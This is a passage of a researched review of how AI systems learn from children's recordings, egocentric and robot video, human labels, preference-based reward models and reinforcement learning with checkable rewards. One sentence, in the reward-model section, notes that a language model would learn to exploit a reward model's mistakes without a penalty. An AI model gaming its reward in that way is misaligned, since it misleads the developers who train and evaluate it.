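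Aw and colleagues warn against comparing 37 per cent directly with 95, because the two systems make different kinds of prediction and need different scoring. They also trained V-JEPA2 with its default settings, which may not suit so little video. Training on BabyView did improve some of V-JEPA2's results. Its score on depth rose from 47 to 68 per cent, and it improved on objects too. A version of DINO trained on the recordings nearly matched the Zero-shot World Model on objects.

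Aw and colleagues tested the effect of the prediction task alone, using a smaller version of their network with 170 million parameters. They kept the data and the network the same but hid 90 per cent of both frames instead of only the second. The score on depth fell from 94.2 to 71.8 per cent and the score on motion from 61.6 to 54.2, though the score on objects barely changed. In the original task, the network has to learn how one frame turns into the next, and it can learn less about this when both frames are mostly hidden.

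#### What is built in, and what went untested

The network learned from the recordings, but the researchers wrote the procedures for getting answers out of it. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have given children equivalent procedures, in the form of brain circuits simple enough for the genome to encode. If so, children would be born with ways of using what they learn, but would still have to learn what objects are and how they behave. This is close to Patel's guess about what people inherit from evolution. It also qualifies Sutton's lesson about general methods, because Aw and colleagues argue that scale is enough when data are plentiful but that built-in structure helps when data are scarce.

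The researchers did not test object permanence, the understanding that a toy still exists after it rolls behind the sofa, because the network receives only two frames and has no memory of earlier ones. They looked at the effect of weight in only 12 scenes and reported no scores for it. The network also makes a single prediction, so when several outcomes are possible it produces a blurred average of them. It was compared with people only on depth, where people judging from a single image scored 84.5 per cent. All the other comparisons are with computer systems. Nobody has yet given children and the network the same tests.

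The network also knows no words. It can outline a cup, but it can't tell that the thing is a cup.

### Learning language from a child's share of text

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023 to build the best language model from the number of words a child could realistically encounter. The main track limits training text to under 100 million words, and a stricter track limits it to under 10 million. Even the larger limit is less than a hundred-thousandth of what a large language model typically trains on.

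By Frank's estimates, children take between ten months and eight years to hear 10 million words, and at least eight years to hear 100 million. BabyLM entrants may go through the text ten times and use as much compute as they like, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). Ten passes over 100 million words is a billion words, about five times what Patel thinks a person hears and reads by adulthood. BabyLM therefore limits how much distinct text a model is trained on, but allows far more practice on that text than a child could get.

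Because the rules limit the amount of training text, entrants improve their scores mainly by changing the method. In the 2025 round, the model that won the 10-million-word track on language tests learned by predicting hidden words anywhere in a sentence, and the way words were hidden changed during training. Other strong entries combined hidden-word prediction with ordinary next-word prediction. As in the Zero-shot World Model, the choice of what to hide affected the results. The organisers ranked entries separately by how closely their behaviour resembled people's, since a model can do well on a grammar test without learning as people do.

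Researchers have found less benefit in making the text itself more childlike. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39 per cent of the text that the first organisers supplied was of a kind a child might plausibly encounter. But a separate study found that training on speech addressed to children did not consistently improve a model's grammar in English, French or German, so the difference between parents' talk and other text seems fairly unimportant for grammar. Most of this work has been in English, but *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese to the 2026 round.

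### Connecting words to things

A model can learn from text that cups hold tea, but to pick out the cup in a picture it also has to connect the word with what cups look like. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) credit Vong and colleagues (2024) with the first attempt to teach a model this kind of connection from a child's own recordings. Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of SAYCam video from one child. The network turned each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers, and training made the two lists more alike when the frame and utterance came from the same moment and less alike when they did not. The network learned to associate some words with the right objects, which showed that a general method can learn something about word meanings from a small part of one child's experience.

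Lin and colleagues extended this work to the much larger BabyView collection. They trained one model by the same matching principle and another to write captions. They repeated this with three other collections, using roughly the same number of pictures and utterances from each. Guessing would score 50 per cent on the test. Each model is tested only on words from its own training data, so it can't fail merely because a word was missing from that data.

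They also measured how well the words fit the pictures in each collection. An existing network scored the similarity between each utterance and its picture, then between utterances and pictures paired at random. The measure runs from 0, if the real pairs score no differently from the random ones, to 1, if the two sets of scores don't overlap.

| Training data | Fit between words and pictures | Matching model | Caption-writing model |
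|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Head-camera video from adults | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

After training on 863 hours of children's recordings, both models scored close to chance. Lin and colleagues used a different test from Vong and colleagues, with cartoons as well as realistic pictures, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. A network could recognise the cups in one family's kitchen but fail on a drawing of a cup. Still, Lin and colleagues' result suggests that the earlier success was narrow.

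The obvious explanation is that people seldom name what a child is looking at. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) notes that most of the speech in SAYCam consists of caregivers' simple instructions and descriptions, and a parent may say "put your shoes on" while the child watches the cat. Faulty transcripts may add to the problem. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* reports a word error rate of 35 per cent for automatic transcripts of BabyView, though it used different software from Lin and colleagues.

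To test the effect of mismatched words directly, Lin and colleagues gave a growing share of the captioned photographs the wrong captions. The matching model scored 66.5 per cent with no captions shuffled, 65.9 with a quarter shuffled and 61.2 with three-quarters shuffled. It fell to chance only when all were shuffled. Even with three-quarters shuffled, it did better than it did on BabyView. Either far fewer than a quarter of the utterances in BabyView fit what the camera shows, or something else about the recordings, such as blur or objects half out of view, also makes them hard to learn from. The caption-writing model was much more sensitive to wrong captions and was already near chance with three-quarters shuffled.

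A model trained only on transcripts of the speech in BabyView learned some grammar, scoring 73 per cent on tests where guessing gives 50. Training it on the pictures as well lowered its average across all the language tests from 72.4 to 71.4 per cent. This agrees with the experiments on web data, in which pictures did little to improve a model's command of language.

Children learn words in these homes, so they must be using something that the models miss. Lin and colleagues suggest several candidates. A parent may be talking about something that happened a moment ago or is about to happen, while the model connects words only with what is on screen when they are spoken. Parents also look at and point to what they mean, and children learn what a word refers to by handling the object. A better method could use timing and pointing, because the recordings already contain some of both, but no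 method can recover how an object felt in the child's hand.

Lin and colleagues have opened a public challenge in which entrants may train models only on BabyView. They will treat any model that closes much of the gap with models trained on web data as evidence that the main obstacle is the learning method, not the amount of data.

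## Video and robot data: what more hours teach

Written instructions for folding a sheet of paper rarely mention that the loose half springs back when you let go, but a video shows it. If the recording also includes finger movements or the commands sent to a robot's motors, it shows the action that came just before. Researchers who think text leaves out too much about the physical world therefore hope that video and recorded actions will supply what is missing. LeCun has founded a company, AMI, to build world models from such data. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that it raised about $1 billion in its first round of funding.

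### How many hours exist

Most robot recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control, a slow and expensive process. *DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists the robot collections that earlier world models used. The five with known lengths range from 130 to 2,900 hours and total about 7,000, less than half the time LeCun's four-year-old has been awake. Those 7,000 hours come to about 750 million tokens at Epoch AI's rough rate of 30 tokens per second of video. A language model trained on 25 trillion tokens receives about 33,000 times as much.

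The web cannot easily make up the difference. Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *EgoDex* that no internet-scale dataset of skilled hand movements exists. Their team at Apple used a headset that tracks every finger joint to record 829 hours of people doing tasks such as tying shoelaces.

Recording people is cheaper than operating robots, and collections of these recordings have grown quickly. Gao and colleagues assembled 44,711 hours, and the robotics company Generalist AI claims more than half a million, recorded with devices that people wear as they work. Half a million hours is about 54 billion tokens by Epoch's rule, which is less than a four-hundredth of the text but 31 times as long as the four-year-old has been awake. By the standard of human experience, a lack of hours is no longer an obvious explanation for a model handling objects badly.

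### Thirty thousand hours of people using their hands

Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026), in *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, measured what a video model learns as the hours of training video increase. They further trained Cosmos 3, NVIDIA's video-generation model, on recordings from about 14,000 people who wore head cameras in 116 kinds of place, including homes, bakeries and repair shops.

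The model receives one frame, a description of the task and a list of how the person's head, arms and fingers will move. It then generates the next 16 frames, which cover 1.6 seconds. The list gives the hand movements, so the model has to predict only how the hands will look and what will happen to the things they touch.

Dong and colleagues tested the model after training on 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 hours of data, with each larger set containing all the smaller ones. The 150 test clips showed other people in other places. For each clip, they compared the outlines of the hands in the generated and real videos, and separately the outlines of the objects being handled. The score is the area the two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover. A square box shifted sideways by a third of its width scores 0.5, and one shifted by a ninth scores 0.8.

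Even a perfect prediction would score less than 1, because the software that traces the outlines makes mistakes. To find the highest possible score, the team traced the same videos several times from different starting frames and measured how closely the tracings agreed. The agreement was 0.93 for hands and 0.90 for objects.

Both scores improved with more video. The hand score improved by 0.12 over the first tenfold increase in video and by 0.06 over the second, and a fitted curve levels off at 0.811. The object score was much lower, but its improvement showed no sign of slowing, so the team couldn't estimate where it would level off.

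They then also gave the model a moving skeleton of the person's arms and hands, drawn at the right place in the picture. After 1,000 hours, this version drew hands more accurately than the original did after 30,000. Its hand score levels off at 0.800, almost the same as the original's. Much of what the original model learned about hands from the extra hours was therefore how to turn a list of joint positions into a picture, which an ordinary graphics program can do.

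The skeleton also made the limit for objects easier to see, because the hands were already nearly as good as they would get and improving them further could do little to raise the object score. With the skeleton, that score rose by 0.056 over the first tenfold increase in video and by 0.035 over the second, reaching 0.527 at 30,000 hours. The fitted curve levels off at 0.565, so more video would add less than 0.04, no matter how many hours were used.

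Quadrupling the number of parameters raised the limit for objects by 0.034 and barely changed the limit for hands. Dong and colleagues estimate that objects would need about six more fourfold increases to match hands, even if each helped as much as the first. That means roughly 4,000 times as many parameters.

#### How much of the gap is the model's fault

Some of the errors are failures to learn how objects behave. In the team's examples, a spoon stays on the table when the hand should lift it, a rigid board stretches, and a cucumber vanishes after a hand passes in front of it.

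Other errors may be unavoidable. One frame doesn't show how heavy a closed box is or how slippery its base is, so nobody could always predict how far it will slide. The figure of 0.90 is the limit of the measuring software, and the best possible predictor might score well below it. People's scores on the same clips would help show how far below, but the study includes none.

The fitted limits also depend on the trend continuing beyond 30,000 hours. Each model went through the recordings once, so more video also meant longer training. Dong and colleagues argue that training the early versions for longer would have made the curve flatter and the limit lower.

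The human video did help with a different body when the team trained the model further on 11 tasks performed by a simulated humanoid robot. Earlier training on 30,000 hours of this video raised the model's object score from 0.70 to 0.73, and adding the skeleton and a change to the training raised it to 0.79. All three scores are higher than those for human video, probably because the simulated objects were rigid and fairly large.

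### Why predicting pixels may waste effort

LeCun argued in 2022 that a model trained to predict every pixel would learn the wrong things. In a video of someone stirring soup, the worktop and cupboards may fill most of the picture and the spoon only 1 per cent. If the error per pixel is the same everywhere, halving it on the spoon reduces the total error by 0.5 per cent. Some details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, are also impossible to predict, and a model trained to predict them wastes capacity.

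Dong and colleagues' training change partly tests this argument. Their model learns by removing random noise from video. With little noise, it can restore a spoon by copying what is still visible nearby, but with a lot, it has to work out where the spoon should be. The team therefore added noise near the hands, wherever something was moving, raising the share of noise from the usual half to as much as 82.5 per cent. They also made errors in these areas count for more.

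| After 10,000 hours, with the skeleton | Hands | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.779 | 0.513 |
| Errors near the hands count for more | 0.781 | 0.516 |
| Extra noise in random places | 0.781 | 0.517 |
| Extra noise near the hands | 0.786 | 0.526 |
| Extra noise and extra weight near the hands | 0.788 | 0.532 |

The full change scored higher than the 0.527 that standard training reached after 30,000 hours, so it improved the object score more than tripling the video did. At 30,000 hours, it raised the object score to 0.546, still 0.35 below the highest measurable score and about 0.25 below the level where the score for hands levels off. The advantage was roughly the same at every amount of video, so the new training improved results without making additional hours more useful.

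These results support LeCun's general point that the training task can hold a model back. Making errors near the hands count for more did almost nothing on its own, which suggests that the main problem isn't that objects cover too few pixels. The extra noise may have worked because it made copying harder.

### Predicting features instead

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns each small patch of a video into numbers called features. A second network, the predictor, uses the features of the visible patches to predict those of the hidden ones. Training reduces the average difference between the predicted and actual features. Because training also shapes the encoder, the features can omit a tree's leaves and keep the path of a ball rolling under the tree.

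The encoder could make this prediction perfect by giving every patch the same numbers. To prevent that, a slowly changing copy of the encoder computes the features to be predicted, and the training step doesn't adjust this copy directly. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* introduced the video version, V-JEPA, in 2024 and found it especially good at recognising fine movements.

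Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters on more than a million hours of video, most of it from YouTube. On six tests of recognising actions and objects, using eleven times as many videos raised the average score by 1 percentage point, and using a larger network added 1.5. In a separate comparison, choosing the YouTube videos more carefully added 1.4 points. For these tests, the choice of videos seems to have mattered at least as much as the amount.

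#### From watching to acting

Watching videos doesn't teach a model what will happen when a robot receives a particular command. Assran and colleagues therefore trained another network on under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. This network predicts the features of the next view from the features of the current view, the arm's position and a command.

The system plans much as the navigation model of Tong and colleagues did, by predicting where possible movements would lead and comparing the results with a photograph of the goal. It samples 800 movements, uses the best ones to guide the next sample and chooses a movement after ten rounds. After the arm moves, the system plans again from the new view.

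The team tested the system in two laboratories from which it had no training data. They compared it with Octo, a system that learns to copy recorded robot movements. The table gives success rates averaged over the two laboratories, with ten attempts per task in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
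| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Octo learned from over a million robot recordings, while V-JEPA 2 used only about 23,000. This suggests that ordinary video can replace a lot of robot data, although planning may also just work better than copying.

Assran and colleagues also tested an earlier Cosmos model, which generates video and had trained on 20 million hours of it. In one laboratory, Cosmos failed every attempt to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts with the cup and 50 per cent with the box. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many possibilities. Planning clearly takes less computation when a model predicts features instead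 of generating video. The test is weaker evidence that predicting features teaches a model more about how objects behave, because Cosmos considered fewer possibilities and, as far as the team knew, nobody had used it to control a robot before.

V-JEPA 2 also needed help from its developers, who tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. For picking up and placing an object, they gave it two photographs of intermediate steps as well as the final goal. Without those photographs, it would have to plan further ahead, and its prediction errors build up over longer plans.

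A later version, V-JEPA 2.1, appeared in 2026. Its title, as cited in *Touch-JEPA* (2026), suggests that it aims at more detailed features. *Touch-JEPA* extends the approach to touch, using video of hands and objects with a limited amount of touch data.

### Where more hours still help

Results from robots are more encouraging than the object scores in generated video. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, a study by NVIDIA and two universities, trained a model on up to 20,854 hours of people handling things. It learned to predict the movements of their wrists and fingers, and its error closely followed a simple formula:

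L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln D

L is the average squared error and D is the amount of video. Zheng and colleagues define D in hours, but their published constants would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, so the constants make sense only if D is in thousands of hours. On that reading, the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000. Each doubling of the video lowers the error by 0.002. At that rate the error would reach zero at about 3 million hours, so the gain per doubling must shrink before then.

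The benefit carried over to a real robot with five-fingered hands. After further training on recordings of the robot itself, usually 100 per task, it attempted five difficult tasks, such as taking a single card from a deck and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe. Its average score, which includes credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of human video to 0.71 with 20,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off.

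However, the model needed more than pictures. When Zheng and colleagues trained it to predict only wrist movements, the robot did poorly on every task. It also learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, succeeding 88 per cent of the time, but only if the model had first trained on 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tasks in matching scenes.

These findings are compatible with Dong and colleagues' because the two teams measured different things. *EgoScale* predicts what hands will do, and the video model also learned to draw hands well. A robot sees the result of each movement and can correct itself, so it may fold a shirt without being able to predict exactly how the cloth will fall. Human video is therefore valuable for building robots, but a robot's success doesn't prove that its model has learned how cloth behaves.

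Gao and colleagues found that action data also matter for models that generate video. On one test, training on human video alone brought no improvement. They then used another network to compress the change between each pair of frames into 32 numbers, which stood in for the action. Adding these numbers helped almost as much as adding precise hand measurements.

More video brought much smaller gains. Increasing the human video from 55 hours to the full 44,711, with the same number of training steps, cut the squared pixel error on one test by only about 2 per cent. This error depends heavily on the background, so it could miss better predictions about objects. Volunteers who compared generated videos preferred the physics of the model trained on human video to that of one trained without it in 62.5 per cent of comparisons.

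#### Company claims

The largest claimed gains come from Generalist AI. In *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025), the company claims that its models' errors fall along a power law as training data increase. It also reports that models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving, and that the quality and diversity of the data mattered more than the amount.

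In April 2026, the company announced GEN-1, the successor to GEN-0. According to The Robot Report, the company claims that GEN-1 has an average success rate of 99 per cent on three tasks (servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones), compared with 64 per cent for GEN-0 and 19 per cent for a model without pretraining. GEN-1 used about an hour of robot data for each task.

If the figures are accurate, the rise from 19 to 64 per cent is good evidence for pretraining on human activity. The rise from 64 to 99 per cent is weaker evidence about the effect of data, because while the training collection nearly doubled, the company also added learning from trial and error, guidance from people and new techniques for running the model. The company acknowledges that some other tasks fall short of 99 per cent.

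### Data, training task or both

The right type of data has not been enough to teach models to predict what happens to objects. Training on tens of thousands of hours of close-up handling still left a large gap, and changing the training task helped more than tripling the amount of video did. The evidence that the task must change is therefore fairly strong, but there is much less evidence that models must stop predicting pixels. Trained on the same children's recordings, the Zero-shot World Model, which predicts pixels, learned simple physical regularities that V-JEPA2 did not.

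Video may also be the wrong type of data for part of the problem. Dong and colleagues note that cameras don't record forces, and that the hand usually hides the point of contact. More video therefore can't supply force measurements, though a model might infer some forces from how things move. Touch sensors could record what happens under the fingers. Physics simulators can provide exact forces, but they are poor at simulating materials such as cloth.

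A fairer test of LeCun's proposal would be to train a pixel model and a feature model on the same 30,000 hours, then have robots plan with each. The overlap scores can't be used to test it, because a feature model such as JEPA produces no pictures to compare.

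## Labels, graded answers and trial and error

Web pages and videos record what people wrote or did, but they rarely include a judgement of whether it was done well. Labels, the third input in the optimistic claim, provide that judgement.

Over about fifteen years, labelling has changed from naming objects in photographs to ranking answers, and then to writing professional tasks and building software for models to practise on. An hour of labelling also provides more training than it used to, because a good test of an answer can grade millions of attempts, whereas a photograph's label applies only to that photograph.

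### From object names to graded work

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, labelled the ImageNet photographs by checking whether each one showed a particular object, such as a teapot. A network trained on these photographs gives a probability to each category. The loss is calculated as in next-token prediction, except that a person supplied the correct answer.

This works badly for requests with many acceptable answers. There is no single correct way to decline a wedding invitation, but most people can say which of two notes they would rather send. OpenAI used such choices to train InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate. They also ranked four to nine of the model's answers at a time, and ranking nine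 answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

Suppose note A is short and warm, note B invents a long illness, and a contractor prefers A. A second network, called the reward model, reads the request with each note and gives each a score, at first 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B. The training program turns the scores into a probability that a person would prefer A:

P(A preferred) = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

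Here the probability is 0.43, and the loss is −ln 0.43, or about 0.85. Training therefore raises A's score and lowers B's. If the scores become 1.1 and −0.4, the probability rises to 0.82 and the loss falls to about 0.20.

After training on tens of thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score notes that nobody has read. The language model then writes new notes, the reward model gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes the wording of high-scoring notes more likely. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the reward when the language model moved far from its earlier behaviour, because it would otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

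Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. The smaller model almost certainly contained less knowledge, but it followed instructions better.

Developers now also pay specialists to write difficult tasks and ways to grade them. A rubric for a letter to a landlord might give three points for the correct notice period and two for a clear demand, and take off five for an invented court case. Another model can apply the rubric, and the total serves as the reward. Other tasks take place in a simulated work environment, such as a copy of an accounting program filled with made-up invoices. The model clicks and types in the program, and a script then checks whether the accounts balance.

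### Do labels scale?

In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues trained image networks on 300 million labelled pictures, more than 200 times as many as in the usual ImageNet training set. Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of pictures, so each tenfold increase in pictures improved performance by roughly the same amount. Google's software, rather than people, had assigned the labels using web pages and other signals, and about a fifth of them were wrong.

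Zhou, Liu and colleagues found almost the opposite for language in *LIMA* (2023). They trained a model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen requests and answers, and raters judged its answers at least as good as those of GPT-4 in 43 per cent of cases. In tests on a smaller model, more varied requests and better answers clearly improved the results, but using up to 16 times as many examples did not.

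The two results are compatible because the labels served different purposes. In the 2017 study, the network learned most of what it knew about pictures from the labels. LIMA had already learned its facts and grammar in pretraining, so its examples mainly had to show it how to answer a request. A thousand examples may be enough for that, but far too few to teach a model tax law.

For harder skills, the difficulty of the problems can matter more than their number. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models on invented word problems that took two to ten arithmetic operations to solve. They then gave the models graded practice on 200,000 samples from one of four ranges of difficulty. Practice on problems like those in pretraining made the models more reliable, but did not increase the share of problems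 they could solve at least once in 128 attempts. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models solved only occasionally, increased that share by as much as 42 per cent. The gains disappeared when the problems were much too hard.

The most useful problems are therefore slightly too hard for a model to solve reliably, and they stop being useful as it improves. A developer has to keep buying new ones, written by people with expertise beyond the model's abilities.

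#### What experts cost

PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys that rate in October 2026. Most of this work pays less. In February, Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026) relayed a Business Insider report on Mercor, which recruits experts for OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Mercor was paying more than $1.5 million a day to over 30,000 contractors, who earned up to $100 an hour. That averages about $50 a day each, so most must work few hours.

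Spending has since grown. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays figures that The Information took from a financial document. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from companies that build foundation models. About two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors, which is roughly $410 million, or $2.3 million a day. In November, investors valued the company at $20 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). Scale AI, Surge AI and others sell similar services, so the industry's total is larger.

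At $100 an hour, $410 million buys about 4 million hours of expert work. If every hour produced 1,000 words, that would be about 5 billion tokens, or 1/5,000 of the 25 trillion tokens in a large pretraining run. Expert labels therefore can't replace the web as a bulk source of text, and their value depends on how much practice each label makes possible for a model.

### Answers that a program can check

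In mathematics and programming, grading can cost almost nothing. A program compares the model's final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Suppose a model tries the same problem 16 times and gets it right four times. If a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, but if all 16 attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

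A network with random parameters would almost always fail. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of learning in chess, using a vocabulary of only 81 tokens and four tokens per move. A network choosing tokens at random would write a given move about once in 43 million attempts. With a normal language model's vocabulary and answers thousands of tokens long, the chance of writing a given answer is negligible. Shen and colleagues conclude that learning from experience alone isn't yet practical for language models, which is why developers start from a pretrained one.

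The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous in early 2025. Its R1-Zero model went straight from pretraining to practice with checkable rewards and became much better at mathematics and programming. However, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. For the finished model, R1, the developers began with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. After a round of graded practice, they trained the model on selected answers and on other material such as writing. They finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also took account of people's preferences. The developers therefore used human judgement before and after the first round of graded practice, although that round could work without it.

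### How far graded practice scales

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's trial-and-error training took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. It also reports that OpenAI increased the compute for this stage more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. Such increases are practical only while the stage uses little compute relative to pretraining. Two tenfold increases from R1-Zero's level would take it to nearly four times the compute used for pretraining.

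Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring what the extra compute buys. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems, going through the collection several times, and tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back. They fitted this curve to the results:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed, C is the compute spent on practice and R₀ is the success rate at the start. A is the ceiling on R, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B at about 2, close to their estimate for their best method, the model makes 90 per cent of the possible gain by the time compute reaches three times M and 99 per cent by ten times M, after which further practice adds very little.

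In their longest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. In their comparison of methods, the 8-billion-parameter model had an estimated ceiling of 0.61, so it would still fail in 39 per cent of attempts after unlimited practice.

That ceiling is not a fixed limit on what trial and error can teach. It depends on technical choices as well as on the model:

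| Change | Effect on the ceiling |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer | Rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A newer formula for the training loss | Rose by a large margin |
| Room for 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Rose, with slower progress at first |
| More problems in each training step | Rose, with slower progress at first |
| A much larger model | Rose, and the larger model overtook the smaller with a sixth of the compute |
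| More attempts per problem but fewer problems per step | Almost none |

Some of these effects overlap. When Khatri and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from their final method, most versions reached a similar ceiling more slowly. But a rounding error had lowered one version's score by nine points, so a plateau in such training is weak evidence that the underlying idea has reached its limit.

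The study also doesn't show whether more labels would help, because its curve assumes a fixed set of problems. But Khatri and colleagues found that dropping problems the model already solved at least 90 per cent of the time raised the ceiling, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding about difficulty.

Predictions of a model's scores are less reliable outside the subject it practises. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted Khatri's curve and a simpler one without a ceiling to two runs in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, then continued both runs to nearly twice the compute. Both curves predicted mathematics scores well, but coding and planning scores much less reliably. A model that practised only mathematics followed the curve without a ceiling more closely, while one that also practised coding began to level off.

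### New abilities or better use of old ones

Higher scores after practice could mean that a model has learned something new, or that it now does reliably what it could already do occasionally. Researchers try to tell the difference by giving the model many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

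A model might solve one problem 40 per cent of the time and a harder one 1 per cent of the time. It averages about 20 per cent on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts at each problem it has a 92 per cent chance of solving the harder one and will almost certainly solve the easier one. If practice changes the two rates to 90 per cent and zero, the single-attempt average more than doubles, to 45 per cent, but the model can no longer solve the harder problem in any number of attempts.

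Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern repeatedly. Models trained on checkable rewards did better with one attempt, but the models they started from overtook them when each was given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 per cent more of the set in 128 attempts before this training than after it. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result, because the team read the original model's solutions to 25 very hard questions and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. By contrast, training a model on new data, in the form of a stronger model's worked solutions, enabled it to solve problems that had been out of its reach.

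Later studies found exceptions. On BoxNet, a puzzle that Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model rarely solved, practice on mathematics raised the model's success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024 attempts. In most of their other comparisons, the success rate with 1,024 attempts fell. Of the trained model's answers to 240 questions, 12.7 per cent used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Training may have added these strategies, but a strategy the original model used 5 per cent of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44 per cent of the time. Cheng and colleagues' theory explains both gains and losses as changes in how often a model uses strategies it already has.

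In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) examined a 1-billion-parameter model at 13 points during such training. Their ability to detect a planted arithmetic mistake from the model's internal activity barely changed, while its activity at the final answer changed a great deal. They conclude that the training alters the model's outputs but not its reasoning. This is weak evidence for a general claim, because the model's accuracy on grade-school problems rose by only 3.3 points, which left little improvement to explain. The share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent, but in a sample of 128 that is only three more problems.

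The effects of practice are easier to see in chess, because researchers can calculate the probability a model gives to every legal move. Shen and colleagues found that practice on easy puzzles mostly strengthened correct moves the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5 per cent probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. The models became better at proposing moves but still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

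*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that practice can build new abilities out of steps a model already performs. This is plausible because a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes a 30-step solution about once in 800 attempts, while one that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time succeeds in more than half of its attempts. This improvement could be called greater reliability or a new ability, but it is a new ability for a user who has no way to check 800 answers.

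Differences in what pretraining had already covered explain much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues tested ordinary mathematics and coding, which are common on the web, whereas Zhang and colleagues found real gains on problems slightly deeper than any in their pretraining data. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues posed the same kinds of sums in two settings, such as a zoo and a school, and varied the second setting's share of the pretraining data. When that share was zero or 0.1 per cent, later practice did not transfer the skill to the second setting. When it was 1 per cent, all of it in very simple problems, the skill transferred even to problems with 20 operations.

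The results of trial-and-error training also depend on the starting model. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), models with 3 billion parameters failed to reason about cause and effect both before and after this training, while models with 7 billion or more generally benefited from it. Shen and colleagues could closely predict a chess model's score after such training from its pretraining loss, and found a similar pattern in a language model trained on mathematics.

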